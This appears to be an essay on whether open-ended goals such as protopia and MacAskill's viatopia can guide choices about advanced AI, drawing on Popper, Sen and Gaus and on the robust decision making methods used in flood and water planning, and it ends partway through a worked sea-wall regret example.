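# Adaptive planning under deep uncertainty as a model for open-ended civilizational goals

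## Goals without endpoints and the charge that they are too vague

Adaptive planning under deep uncertainty is a family of methods for making long-lived decisions when nobody can give reliable odds on the future. Engineers and policy analysts use it mostly for flood defence and water supply. Both have goals without endpoints, meaning goals that name a direction or a standard to maintain but no final state that would complete them. Some philosophers and futurists propose a much larger goal of this kind, in which humanity keeps improving its situation without fixing an ideal society to arrive at. Critics reply that such a goal is too vague to settle real choices, above all those forced by advanced AI. The planners' experience is relevant to this dispute because they have spent decades committing public money in pursuit of goals with no end date.

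### Utopia, protopia and viatopia

Utopian thinking starts from a picture of the ideal society and works back to the steps that would produce it. The philosopher Karl Popper attacked this approach in a 1940 lecture, *Ideal and reality in society*, but first gave the case for it. The argument is that rational action needs an aim, and intermediate aims make sense only as steps towards an ultimate one, so a politician should settle on the ideal state before doing anything else. Popper answered that the ideal will change, because rebuilding a whole society takes longer than one set of leaders will last and their successors will have other ideals. Steps already taken may then lead away from the new aim. When the ideal is very distant, people can hardly tell whether a given step went towards it. He also expected such projects to end in dictatorship. A planner who remakes everything at once has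 to override many complaints, and so loses the information that would show which measures had failed.

Popper's alternative was "piecemeal engineering". Reformers look for the greatest and most urgent evils, change one institution at a time (such as a health insurance scheme or an arbitration court), and make corrections after seeing the results. He thought people would agree about existing suffering far more readily than about perfection, and that a failed reform of one institution does limited damage. Reformers could still have an ideal in mind, but their method makes no use of it.

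Kevin Kelly, an American writer on technology, called a similar outlook protopia in *Protopia*, a 2011 post on his blog, The Technium. A protopia is a society that gets a little better step by step, with no ideal end state. In a fuller essay of July 2026, Kelly calls it "more a direction than a destination" and puts the improvement at one or two per cent a year, compounded. In his account, every invention solves one problem and creates others, so the number of problems need not fall, but people's range of options grows. Three hundred years ago, most people could be farmers or farmers' wives, or perhaps a blacksmith or a baker. Kelly judges a policy by whether it increases options, as investment in science does and war does not. He adds the condition that no catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war or an asteroid strike interrupts the compounding.

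Utopian aims still have defenders. Cave (2026) argues in *Principles for a New Utopianism* that a society facing transformation by AI must decide which transformations it wants, and proposes a pragmatic utopianism of "humility and hope".

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research nonprofit Forethought, takes a third position. He and the philosopher Toby Ord had earlier promoted the "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from calamity and debates what the most flourishing society would be before trying to build it. *Viatopia*, which Forethought published in January 2026, generalises the idea. A viatopia is an intermediate state from which society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. MacAskill compares it to high ground that lost travellers climb to survey the terrain before choosing a destination. Candidates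 include the long reflection and the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities try out different ideals and anyone may leave.

The newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, gives a numerical definition in its footnotes. Suppose a highly intelligent and well-informed observer ranks all the ways history could go, weighted by how likely each looks today. The outcome at the 99.99th percentile is the "best feasible outcome"; call its value B. A society is a viatopia if the expected value of its future is at least 0.5B. A society with a 60 per cent chance of reaching B and a 40 per cent chance of a future worth nothing therefore qualifies, with an expected value of 0.6B, while a society certain of a comfortable future worth 0.4B does not.

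### The charge against protopia

MacAskill shares the distrust of utopias, but he objects that protopianism gives too little guidance on priorities. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans in every domain, to bring many huge problems at once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) had already listed AI takeover, highly destructive technologies, concentration of power and the moral status of digital minds among them. A rule of fixing the most pressing problem and then the next gives little help when many are urgent at the same time. His example is whether society should accelerate AI, to cure disease and reach abundance as soon as possible, or slow down and invest in wisdom, security and the ability to coordinate. He argues in the Forethought essay that protopianism alone either cannot help with this choice or favours short-term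 wins at the expense of the long term.

The choice is a good test because any proposed guide to open-ended aims should be of some use to a person facing that choice.

Popper and Kelly offer more guidance here than MacAskill suggests. Popper ranked reducing suffering above increasing happiness, a rule that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* calls negative utilitarianism. He also warned against sweeping changes whose consequences nobody can calculate, and a headlong rush to superintelligence looks like one. Kelly supplies a direction, which is toward more options, and rules out catastrophic interruption. But Popper's rule gives no way to weigh the certain suffering from disease now against the possible suffering from an AI catastrophe later, and his warning would also apply to a worldwide slowdown. Kelly does not say how much risk of interruption a given gain in options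 would justify. The charge of vagueness therefore holds on the trade-off, which is the part that matters for the test question.

In an April 2026 interview with MacAskill for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin suggested that protopians could reply that if AI might kill everyone soon, that is a near-term problem too. MacAskill answered that such a danger is harder to evaluate, and that protopianism still gives no basis for calling one problem much more important than another. Wiblin also asked whether viatopia was itself "slightly vacuous". MacAskill conceded that it is not the most substantive idea and said it is meant as a framework for organising thought.

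He does give it some content. The political philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill proposes "societal primary goods", which would benefit a society whatever future its members are aiming at:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to coordinate, so as to avoid war and other destructive competition
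- the ability to reap gains from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

He also lists conditions that help a society steer, including keeping many futures possible and arranging public deliberation so that better arguments win over time. He calls the whole list provisional.

The list has the same difficulty MacAskill found in protopia. Faster AI could bring abundance and knowledge sooner, while slower AI may keep catastrophic risk low, and the list doesn't assign weights to these goods. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay also appeared as *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, pointed out that protopians plausibly pursue the same goods and asked for cases in which the two views recommend different actions. The interview contains a partial answer, MacAskill's suggestion that someone aiming for viatopia might rank avoiding a permanently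 bad future above getting the benefits quickly. A protopian who counted only visible gains would not share that ranking.

Even so, he does not favour a pause in AI development. In the same 80,000 Hours interview he called the pause proposals he had seen counterproductive. He argued that a ban on training new models would leave companies free to stockpile chips, so progress would be faster than before once somebody broke the ban. He saw more promise in slowing the growth of computing power, and more still in easier measures such as requiring companies to publish how their AI should behave and to prove that it does. Someone could accept his ranking and still disagree with him about all of this, because the disagreement is about what a pause would cause.

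### Risk and deep uncertainty

A little arithmetic separates the parts of the test question. Let C be the cost of delay: the cures and comforts that arrive late. Let L be the loss if a catastrophe happens, and let r be the amount by which slowing down reduces the probability of one. In the simplest expected-value treatment, slowing down is worthwhile if

r × L > C.

If L were 1,000 times C, a slowdown would be worthwhile if it cut the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. This comparison requires values for L, C and the reduction in probability, but not a blueprint of an ideal society.

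When people have such numbers, they face risk in the ordinary sense. A life insurer does not know which customers will die this year, but it has good tables of how many will, so it can price its policies. Classical decision analysis also uses probabilities. The analyst lists the actions, gives each possible outcome a probability and a utility (a number for how much the decision maker wants it), and picks the action with the highest expected utility. *Decision-making Under Deep Uncertainty* (2024), a chapter in a book on climate risk, calls this procedure useful for "tame or simple problems" but severely limited for complex decisions with serious consequences, such as those on climate change or pandemics.

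Deep uncertainty is a situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely its possible futures are, or how to value the outcomes. Any one of these is enough to make the calculation unreliable, and the choice about AI has all three. MacAskill and the advocates of a pause disagree about how the system works, because they disagree about whether a pause would reduce the danger or let it build up. There are no past superintelligences from which to estimate the probability of catastrophe. L also depends on values. It is enormous even for someone who counts only people now alive, and many orders of magnitude larger for someone who also counts everyone who might live over the coming millennia and thinks their lives could be very good.

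The numerical definition of viatopia has the same problem. It requires knowing the probability of every possible history and a scale of value for comparing them, so MacAskill imagines an ideal observer who knows both. This makes the concept clear, but it does not help a government decide whether a particular policy brings society closer to the 0.5B line.

### Endpoints, directions and thresholds

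Much of the argument about vagueness fails to distinguish three kinds of aim. A person who wants to look after their health might resolve to finish a marathon next spring. That is an endpoint, a final state that they will either have reached or not by the day after the race. They might instead want to become fitter, which is a direction. It defines what counts as better, and there is always further to go. Or they might want always to be able to climb the stairs to their fourth-floor flat without stopping. That is a threshold, a minimum acceptable level of performance, and they could meet it today but fail to meet it in ten years.

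Without the marathon as a goal, this person can still use the direction to choose a walk over an afternoon on the sofa. The direction is less useful for choosing between swimming, which would help their heart, and lifting weights, which would help their back, because "fitter" covers both and doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other. The threshold can settle some of these choices. For example, if their back is what makes them stop on the stairs, lifting weights takes priority.

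Having no endpoint and being too vague are thus different complaints. An aim is too vague for a given choice if people who accept it and agree about the facts can still rank the options differently. Many endpoints are vague by this standard. "A perfectly just society," for example, names a final state but leaves almost everything open. An aim that never ends can be quite exact, such as a city's aim to keep the chance of flooding in any year below one in a thousand. MacAskill's own position depends on this difference, because viatopia names no final destination either. He objects that protopia fails to rank the options. Some critics make the stronger claim that nobody can rank options at all without some idea of the best outcome. That claim needs a philosophical reply.

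The clause about agreeing on the facts also matters, because two people can share an aim and still disagree about what a pause would do. Making the aim more precise will not resolve that disagreement, so they need a way to choose while the facts remain in dispute.

### Why floods and water supply are a test case

Planners of flood defences and water supply routinely have to act on goals that have no endpoint. A city that keeps the sea out this century will want to keep it out in the next. Yet planners must commit money now, because barriers and reservoirs take years to design and build and then stand for decades. A council that waits for certainty about sea level may be flooded before it acts. The uncertainty is deep because future sea level depends on emissions that governments have not yet decided on and on ice sheets whose behaviour scientists still debate, and because residents disagree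 about how much a marsh is worth compared with a row of houses.

These planners have developed methods for this. In robust decision making, they test plans against many possible futures and look for ones that do acceptably well across them. In adaptive pathways, they set out alternative sequences of actions, with conditions for moving from one to the next. Both methods have been used long enough to have a track record.

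Plans of this kind often carry a date such as 2100, which is a planning horizon, the last year for which the analysts count costs and damages. It is not an endpoint, because planners expect the city to need defences after that year, and no particular condition of the city in 2100 would complete the work. The date can still affect which investments planners choose. If a wall built in 2080 would last a hundred years, a calculation that stops at 2100 counts only the first twenty years of its benefits, so late investments look worse than they are.

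Whether any of this answers MacAskill depends on three questions. Do the methods avoid endpoints, or does the planning horizon or the list of objectives reintroduce one? Did they guide choices, or did ministers decide for other reasons and commission the analysis afterwards? Do they transfer to AI? A river authority can measure the water level with a gauge and usually has years to act on it. Governments have no comparable measure of wisdom or of the danger of losing control of an AI system, and they may have far less time to act.

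## Whether choosing the better requires knowing the best

Some critics of open-ended goals claim that nobody can rank options without an idea of the best outcome. Political philosophers have argued over this claim since the mid-2000s, as part of a debate about ideal theory, the attempt to describe a perfectly just society. Rawls thought reformers needed such a description before they turned to actual injustices, both as a standard for judging existing institutions and as a long-term target for reform. People might need an ideal for only one of these purposes. For example, they may be able to tell which of two institutions is more just without an ideal, but still need one to avoid spending years on the wrong reforms.

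### Judging without a perfect case

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2008), a lecture that shares its title with his later book, that judging one society more just than another does not require an ideal. He compares the United States, where more than 40 million people then had no medical insurance, with a version of the country that had insured them all but solved none of its other problems. A theory that only separates perfectly just societies from unjust ones would classify both as unjust, although the second is clearly an improvement. Such a theory would also have given no support to eighteenth-century opponents of slavery unless they took on every other injustice of their time.

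Sen's reason is that a comparison of two things depends only on those two. Someone can prefer a Picasso to a Dalí without first describing the perfect picture. A critic might object that nobody has an idea of the perfect picture, whereas many philosophers think they can describe the perfect society. Sen grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that knowing that Everest is the highest mountain does not help anyone find out whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley.

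Sen thinks societies cannot be ranked by how close they are to the ideal, because they fall short of it in different ways. One may restrict free speech while another distributes income unfairly, and a description of the ideal provides no way to weigh these failings against each other. A society can also become worse as it becomes more like the ideal. A perfectly honest society would have no auditors, for example, but a real government that dismissed its auditors would make its society worse.

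*Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, agrees with Sen that improvement deserves priority but denies that ideal theory is redundant. Reformers have to weigh principles against each other, and may have to decide whether to sacrifice one generation for the sake of later ones. The post argues that theorising about such questions requires an account of the ideal. The questions do require weights for the principles, but it's hard to see why those weights must come from an account of the ideal. To pick out the perfect society, a philosopher must already know how much equality would justify a given loss of liberty, and the same weights can then rank imperfect societies directly. Imagining an ideal society may help people discover what they value, but imagining a tyranny may also help them do this.

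Sen accepts that his approach leaves some options unranked. Suppose policy P leaves everyone better fed and freer than policy Q, while policy R leaves them better fed than Q but less free. People who value both food and freedom can agree that P beats Q and still disagree about Q and R. Mathematicians call a ranking that can leave some pairs open a partial ordering. Sen thinks some of the gaps may be permanent, either because information is missing or because the considerations are too different to reconcile. He also notes that a series of pairwise comparisons need not lead to a best option. A best option is guaranteed only when the set of options is finite and the ranking is complete (it covers every pair) and transitive (if x beats y and y beats z, then x beats z).

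The gaps in the ranking matter for the charge of vagueness. Most people agree that ending widespread hunger would be an improvement, but the ranking may well leave open whether accelerating AI is better than slowing it. A picture of the perfect society would not settle that choice, because both sides could accept the same picture and still disagree about how much risk to take to get there sooner.

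### Deciding in small steps

In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom described how officials choose policies without a complete ranking. In the textbook method, an official lists all the relevant values, surveys all the possible policies, traces their consequences and picks the best. Lindblom argued that nobody can do this for a complex problem. Officials instead compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, choose, watch what happens and choose again. He called this the method of successive limited comparisons.

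In one of his examples, an official has to move tenants out of condemned buildings. The official wants to do this quickly, find the tenants decent homes and avoid friction with the neighbourhoods that receive them. Few people could say what each of these aims is worth in general. But suppose two plans differ only in that one finishes a month earlier and the other finds better flats for twenty families. The official then has to decide only whether the month is worth more than the better flats.

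Small steps have practical advantages too. Officials can predict most of what a slightly different policy would do from their experience with the present one, and they can reverse a small mistake. People can also agree on a step without agreeing on why it is good. Lindblom noted that liberals in Congress supported the extension of old-age insurance to strengthen welfare programmes, while conservatives supported it to reduce union demands for private pensions. But he conceded that officials who work this way can overlook excellent policies simply because nothing in the recent series of steps suggests them.

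Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, psychology and computer science, went further and questioned the idea of a final goal. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, he compares long-term social planning to painting in oils. Each patch of colour gives the painter new ideas, and the aim changes as the picture develops. Like Popper, Simon expects later generations to revise any goal that planners set today. He therefore treats what planners call final goals as criteria for choosing the starting conditions they leave to their successors. He suggests leaving them as many options as possible, few irreversible commitments, and a better stock of knowledge.

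These criteria can rank options without specifying an endpoint. If two power stations produce the same electricity at the same cost but only one leaves long-lived waste, the other is better. Simon's criteria also include much of what MacAskill later asked of a viatopia. But they share a weakness with Kelly's protopia, because Simon doesn't say how much present benefit the living should give up for their successors' options.

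### When an improvement leads to a dead end

Frances Kamm, in *Sen on Justice and Rights*, notes that Sen neither offers a theory of ideal justice nor pursues the ideal in action. The philosopher A. John Simmons had objected to the second omission in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). Simmons accepted that people can compare two imperfect societies, but he argued that a step that looks like progress can block the way to justice, so reformers should ask whether it is part of a feasible route to the ideal. In his view, knowing which of two imperfect societies is more just is enough to choose between them only if both are equally good places from which to reach the ideal.

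Sen's example illustrates this. A government might give tax relief to employers who buy medical insurance for their staff. More people would be insured, which is an improvement, but insurers and insured employees would then have a reason to oppose any later scheme that covered everyone on equal terms. A reformer who considered only the next step would support the tax relief, while one who looked further ahead might reject it and wait for the general scheme.

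In a simple example, four social arrangements, A, B, C and D, lie in a row and are worth 5, 7, 4 and 10 respectively. A society can move only between neighbouring arrangements. If it starts at A and accepts only improvements, it stops at B, a local optimum, because both of B's neighbours are worse. To reach D, the best of the four, it must pass through C.

Suppose the society counts the next hundred years, values each year equally, and would spend twenty of those years at C if it tried to cross. Compared with staying at B, each year at C loses 3 points and each year at D gains 3. A successful crossing therefore loses 60 points and then gains 240. If the crossing fails, the society might return to B after the twenty years, losing 60, or remain at C for the whole century, losing 300. The table gives the probability of success above which crossing has the higher expected value. The last column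 shows what happens if D is really worth 8.

| If the crossing fails | D is worth 10 | D is worth 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The society returns to B | 25% | 75% |
| The society remains at C | 62.5% | about 94% |

The possibility of return makes a large difference, and so does a modest error about the value of D. The horizon also matters, because if the society counted only forty years, even a certain arrival at a D worth 10 would only make up for the years at C. The sums also leave out a question of fairness, since some of the people who live through C will die before anyone reaches D.

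To justify the crossing, the society needs to know roughly what D is worth, how likely C is to lead there, how long the journey takes and whether it can turn back. It does not need to know that D is the best possible arrangement. Simmons could reply that D may be a dead end that cuts the society off from some arrangement E worth 20. That is a good reason to look further ahead, but the society can still do this by comparing paths, such as "a century at B" and "twenty years at C and eighty at D", and it can add a path to E if anyone can describe one.

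The trap therefore comes from a rule about which moves to accept. *Political Idealism Leads Us Astray*, an article from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, calls this rule "just go up". Sen's argument does not limit comparison to neighbouring options or to the next few years. Lindblom's officials are more exposed to the trap because they consider only policies close to the present one.

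### How far ahead anyone can see

The political philosopher Gerald Gaus, who wrote *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, accepted that dead ends are common but doubted that anyone knows enough about distant societies to plan a way around them. He called the dilemma "The Choice", between "relatively certain (perhaps large) local improvements in justice" (quoted in *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal*, 2017) and the pursuit of an ideal that is much less certain.

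In a reply to his critics, Gaus (2018) imagines a society that has to organise public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs, and can leave each to the market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote. At present a bureaucracy supplies public goods and the market handles everything else. A democratic socialist scores this arrangement at 50. Her ideal, which she scores at 100, leaves private goods to the market and puts the other three to a vote.

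Suppose the society starts by putting public goods to a vote. It now looks more like her ideal, but its score may fall to 40, because incomes still come from the market and the rich may use their money to control the vote. Suppose instead that a bureaucracy takes over the distribution of incomes. Fairer distribution might raise the score to 60, but the change would also create a powerful class of experts and lead the society away from self-government, and therefore away from her ideal.

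Gaus thinks such conflicts are almost unavoidable in a complex society, and he supports this with the biologist Stuart Kauffman's model of genes. An organism has N genes, and the contribution of each one depends on K others. When K is zero, each gene contributes independently, so improving one at a time leads to the best combination. When K is above zero, the same process can end at a local optimum, a combination that no single change improves even though a better one exists. When K is at its maximum, an organism's fitness gives no indication of the fitness of another that differs by a single gene. Gaus treats institutions like the genes. Even his example with four areas of life has 81 possible arrangements, and ten areas would have 59,049, so nobody can try them all.

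Knowledge of these arrangements is also uneven. Social scientists have studied markets in private goods and how markets distribute incomes, so they can say something about a society that differs from the present one in a single respect. Gaus's socialist cannot predict the second step towards her ideal with any confidence, let alone the ideal itself. He argues that she would almost certainly change her estimate of the ideal if she ever got close to it. He calls pursuing the ideal an exercise in Knightian uncertainty (after the economist Frank Knight), in which nobody has usable probabilities.

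In the case of the four arrangements, people at B therefore have a fair idea of what they would lose at C, but can only guess what D is worth and whether they would get there. The table shows what probability of getting there they need, but not what the actual probability is. According to the Niskanen Center article, Gaus concludes that Sen is more right than wrong.

David Wiens argues in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor* (2017) that the image of climbing mountains has misled the debate. In the alternative model that Gaus attributes to him, people rank the feasible societies and choose the highest. No society in this model is near to or far from another, so the conflict between improving and approaching the ideal never arises. Gaus replies that the model suits a consumer choosing from a shelf better than a manufacturer developing a product, who does not yet have designs for most of the possibilities.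 A society, like the manufacturer, has to build from what it already has.

It is harder to say how often real societies face The Choice. Gaus cites fieldwork by the political scientists Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who found that the rules making up an institution depend strongly on each other and on local conditions. This supports the claim that institutions interact, but it doesn't show how many dead ends the interactions create. Gaus may also overstate how much of a barrier distance is. A country can be familiar with arrangements that are far from its own institutions. One without universal medical insurance, for example, can study several countries that have it, although nobody has that kind of evidence about a society with superintelligence.

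Gaus also offers ways to look beyond the neighbourhood without committing everything to an ideal. His manufacturer has most of her research teams refine the current product, because they can often tell whether a small change will help. A few teams work on radical designs that may fail. Without these teams, she might end up with a product that no small change could improve, like the engineers perfecting the Betamax video recorder.

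People with other ways of looking at society can help too. Someone who saw bureaucratic control of incomes as a move towards democratic socialism would find that the improvement from 50 to 60 also led towards the ideal, so they would not face The Choice at that point. Gaus admits that people with very different outlooks often find each other barely intelligible. He hopes they will still exchange ideas through intermediaries, as when an evangelical Christian talks to a Catholic scientist, who talks to a secular scientist.

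### The narrow target

The difficulty grows if very good societies are rare. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) argues that a future could be wonderful by present standards and still be far worse than it might have been. The standard is again the best feasible future. A future with at least 90 per cent of that value is a "eutopia", and one with at least 50 per cent is "mostly great". MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reaching such a future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The crew's chances depend on the size of the island, how well they navigate and how many boats they can send.

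James Brobin's *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (2026) gives several of their reasons for thinking the island small. Past societies tolerated slavery and other moral catastrophes, and a future society could tolerate its own without noticing. It might mistreat digital minds or adopt a mistaken view about how many people there should be. A paradise confined to Earth might forgo most of the value that settling space would make possible. The value of a future may also be the product of many factors, so that one bad factor could spoil it, as chronic pain can spoil an otherwise good life. If ten factors each reached 90 per cent of their maximum, the future would have about 35 per cent of its potential value, too little to count as mostly great.

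MacAskill compares ensuring humanity's survival with improving its future if it survives. In his example, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and its future, if it survives, will have 10 per cent of the best feasible value. Removing the whole risk to survival would add 2 per cent of the best feasible value (0.2 × 0.1). Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72 per cent (0.8 × 0.9), which is 36 times as much. These figures depend heavily on the best case. MacAskill also notes that raising the value of surviving futures from 10 to 12.5 per cent would be as good as removing the risk entirely. This smaller comparison does not depend on the best case, because both changes multiply the expected value by 1.25 whatever the best feasible future is worth. Choosing between these two projects would therefore not require knowing how good the best feasible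 future is.

Small improvements can reach even a narrow target if the total is the product of ten factors that do not affect each other, because raising any one factor raises the total. Dead ends appear when raising one factor lowers another. But if one factor is at zero, gains in the other nine do not raise the total, and people who do not know that the tenth exists will think they are making progress. Comparing options carefully will not correct this mistake if a society is using the wrong criteria.

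One reply to the narrow-target argument is that the factors may not multiply. If the value of a future is their average, ten factors at 90 per cent give a total of 90 per cent, which is just enough to count as a eutopia. Another reply is that value may level off. Someone who thinks that a free, prosperous and peaceful society already has most of what matters will not mind much if distant galaxies stay empty, so for them the target is wide. The argument is strongest for people who think that value keeps rising with the number of good lives.

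Another reply is that the target is small but people can be expected to find it, since they already agree on a good deal and advanced AI might help them reason about the rest. Brobin reports the authors' answer that much of today's agreement concerns things that are useful for almost any purpose, and that people may diverge once they can pursue their ultimate aims directly. If so, people may agree on MacAskill's own "societal primary goods" only for a time. Groups with different values could still trade, each giving the other what it cares about most, but being able to bargain would also let them make threats. MacAskill thinks the strongest objection is the practical one that it is unclear how much anyone today can do to improve the distant future.

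If the target is narrow and unfamiliar, that is a reason for society to get better at finding it before choosing an ideal to pursue. MacAskill says that people should assume they have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and he calls committing to a particular vision today "a great mistake". His view is close to Simon's advice to leave successors with more knowledge and more options.

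### What argument alone can settle

Sen's argument answers the claim that people cannot rank options without an idea of the best. People can compare two arrangements, and even two long paths, using the values they already have, although some pairs may remain unranked. Simmons and Gaus give good reasons to look beyond the next step, but Gaus also gives equally good reasons to distrust people's judgments about what lies further ahead.

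Whether institutions can act on such comparisons is a question about their methods and records, not one that philosophical argument can answer. A democracy that spent twenty years at C, with an election every four years, would hold five elections on the way, and at each one an opposition party could promise to go straight back to B. A ministry that was comfortable at B might never pay anyone to investigate D. To cross sensibly, a government would have to track its results honestly, keep the option of turning back, and notice in time when it should use that option.

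## How robust decision making compares plans without a forecast

Comparing two plans requires some idea of what each would lead to, but under deep uncertainty people disagree about this. Robust decision making lets them compare plans despite their disagreement by testing each plan against many possible futures. Robert Lempert, who developed the method with colleagues at the RAND Corporation, likens it to Sen's way of judging societies. People debate, choose, learn and choose again, without first agreeing on a perfect outcome.

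### Origins at RAND

In the early 1980s, RAND used detailed computer simulations of combat to advise the US government on weapons and strategy. When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in April 1982, the British task force faced a long voyage, and everyone knew which forces each side had. RAND staff who distrusted the simulations challenged the modellers to predict the war before the task force arrived. The modellers declined, saying that their models provided insight rather than predictions. The sceptics wondered how useful that insight could be if nobody would trust the models' predictions.

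In 1993, Steven Bankes of RAND distinguished exploratory models from models that gather the known facts about a system and, once tested, can stand in for it, as an engineer's model can stand in for a bridge. An exploratory model only works out what would follow if certain assumptions were true. A single run proves little, but thousands of runs with different assumptions can show which assumptions a plan depends on. Kwakkel and Haasnoot (2019), in *Supporting DMDU*, add that people need computers for this because they reason badly about complex systems unaided, tending to ignore feedback and delays.

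RAND combined exploratory models with a technique it had developed to help the US Army revise its plans after the Cold War. Planners using this technique go through a written plan and mark the assumptions that, if false, would cause it to fail. They then try to make those assumptions less likely to fail, prepare fallbacks, and choose signposts, indicators that would warn them of trouble. By 2003, when RAND published a study of how to plan for the next hundred years, the combination was called robust decision making.

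In robust decision making, the parties start with the plans and ask what would make each one fail. They don't have to agree on the probabilities first, as they must in classical decision analysis before the analyst can rank the options. People with different expectations may then settle on the same plan, much as Lindblom's liberals and conservatives supported the same insurance bill for different reasons. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommends the method when the future is too hard to predict with traditional analysis alone.

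### The five steps

Lempert's chapter "Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty", in *Uncertainty in Climate Change Research* (Mearns, Forest and colleagues, 2025), divides robust decision making into five steps. An early study illustrates these steps. Robalino and Lempert (2000) asked whether governments that want to cut greenhouse gas emissions should subsidise clean technology as well as tax carbon.

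The first step is to frame the decision. The parties list the uncertainties, the actions they could take and the measures by which they will judge the results, and the analysts build a model that links them. Robalino and Lempert compared a tax, a subsidy, both together and neither. They judged each option by the present value of world economic output and by emissions in the middle of the century. In their model, simulated producers chose between energy technologies and learned from each other's experience. The model had thirty uncertain inputs, such as how quickly new technologies would become cheaper and how much damage climate change would do.

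The second step is to run every plan through many futures, each of which is a complete set of values for the uncertain inputs. Robalino and Lempert looked for futures that were as varied as possible but still reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000. They found 1,611, and emissions by mid-century differed between them by up to a factor of ten.

In step three the analysts look for the conditions in which each plan does badly, and in step four they compare the trade-offs. The tax alone did best where climate change did little damage or markets spread new technology smoothly. The combination did best elsewhere, and was only slightly worse where the tax was better. Robalino and Lempert charted which policy had the better expected result for each pair of probabilities of these conditions, without settling on any one pair. *Tough enough?*, by the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022),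 reports that the combination did better when serious climate damage and poorly working markets were both at least moderately likely.

Step five is to revise the plans, add futures and repeat. Robalino and Lempert had drawn their conclusion by varying only a few of the thirty inputs, so they used a computer to vary the others and search for futures that would overturn it. They found no plausible ones.

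The policies in this study were adaptive. The carbon tax would rise each year but fall back to its original level in a recession, and the subsidy would end once the technology had either gained a large enough market share or clearly failed to. The model assumed that later governments would keep to these rules.

### Finding the conditions in which a plan fails

*Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson 2018) describes a stylised study of Boston's reservoirs that shows how a plan can define the futures that matter. The plan was to leave the reservoirs as they were, and the standard was a 95 per cent chance of meeting demand in any year. The researchers calculated which combinations of temperature and rainfall would take the system below that standard. Higher temperatures increase evaporation, so a warmer climate needs more rain. A single line on a graph of temperature and rainfall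 separated the climates that were too dry from those that were wet enough. Climate scientists then had to judge only how likely the region was to end up on the dry side, which is easier than forecasting its climate in detail.

With a dozen or more uncertainties, there is no simple boundary between the futures in which a plan succeeds and those in which it fails. Analysts then use scenario discovery, in which an algorithm searches the results for a short description of the futures in which the plan fails. Groves and Lempert applied it in 2007 to water supply on the southern California coast. They compared 24 strategies up to 2030, sampling 500 combinations of 16 uncertain inputs. They focused on the strategy that looked best under the state's demand forecast, and counted it as failing wherever another strategy beat it by more than a set amount.

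The algorithm described the failures with two boxes that used only three of the sixteen inputs: population growth, the cost of improving efficiency, and how much water people would save without any new programme. The strategy supplied too little water in the "Rapid Growth" box and more than people needed, at unnecessary cost, in the "Soft Landing" box. A water manager can remember both scenarios and watch for signs of either.

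The boxes separated failures from successes fairly roughly. Together they contained 75 per cent of the failures, but only 61 per cent of the runs inside "Rapid Growth" and 63 per cent of those inside "Soft Landing" were failures. Helgeson explains that analysts accept such errors to keep the description simple enough to use. More boxes with more complicated edges would fit the results better, but managers would find them harder to understand.

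### Several objectives at once

Robalino and Lempert could judge their policies mainly by economic output, but many public decisions have objectives that people are unwilling to combine into one number. In many-objective robust decision making, a computer searches for plans that no other plan beats on every objective, and people then choose among them.

Helgeson gives the example of four connected reservoirs on the Red River in Vietnam, which are used for hydropower, farming and protecting Hanoi from floods. Each plan was a rule, defined by 176 numbers, for how much water to release each day. In one version of the analysis, Quinn and colleagues ran each rule through 1,000 simulated patterns of inflow. They scored it on each objective by its tenth-worst result, so that a good average could not make up for bad years.

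*On Considering Robustness in the Search Phase of Robust Decision Making* (Bartholomew and Kwakkel, 2020) compares three versions of robust decision making. Analysts can search for plans that do well in one reference future and then test them in others, search separately in several futures, or make robustness part of the search from the start.

None of these versions supplies the weights missing from Kelly's protopia and MacAskill's list of societal primary goods. A government can use them to see how much flood protection it would give up for more hydropower, but it still has to decide whether the trade is worthwhile.

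### A worked example

The council of an imaginary coastal town is considering three plans. It can build a high sea wall now, wait, or build a low wall that it will enlarge if a tide gauge shows the sea rising quickly. In future 1 the sea hardly rises, and in future 2 it rises slowly. In future 3 it rises quickly and the gauge gives enough warning to enlarge the wall. In future 4 the warning comes late, and the town floods before the wall is enlarged.

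The loss from a plan is the cost of building plus the damage from flooding, in millions of pounds. Regret is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan would have done there. If L(p, f) is the loss from plan p in future f, then

regret(p, f) = L(p, f) − the lowest loss that any plan achieves in f.

In future 3, for example, the best plan is to build now, which loses 10. Waiting loses 30, so its regret is 20. The table shows the regret in brackets after each loss.

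| Plan | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 | Largest regret, futures 1–3 | Largest regret, futures 1–4 | Futures with a loss of 15 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 (10) | 10 (2) | 10 (0) | 10 (0) | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Wait | 0 (0) | 8 (0) | 30 (20) | 30 (20) | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Small step, then enlarge on a signal | 4 (4) | 8 (0) | 14 (4) | 22 (12) | 4 | 12 | 3 |

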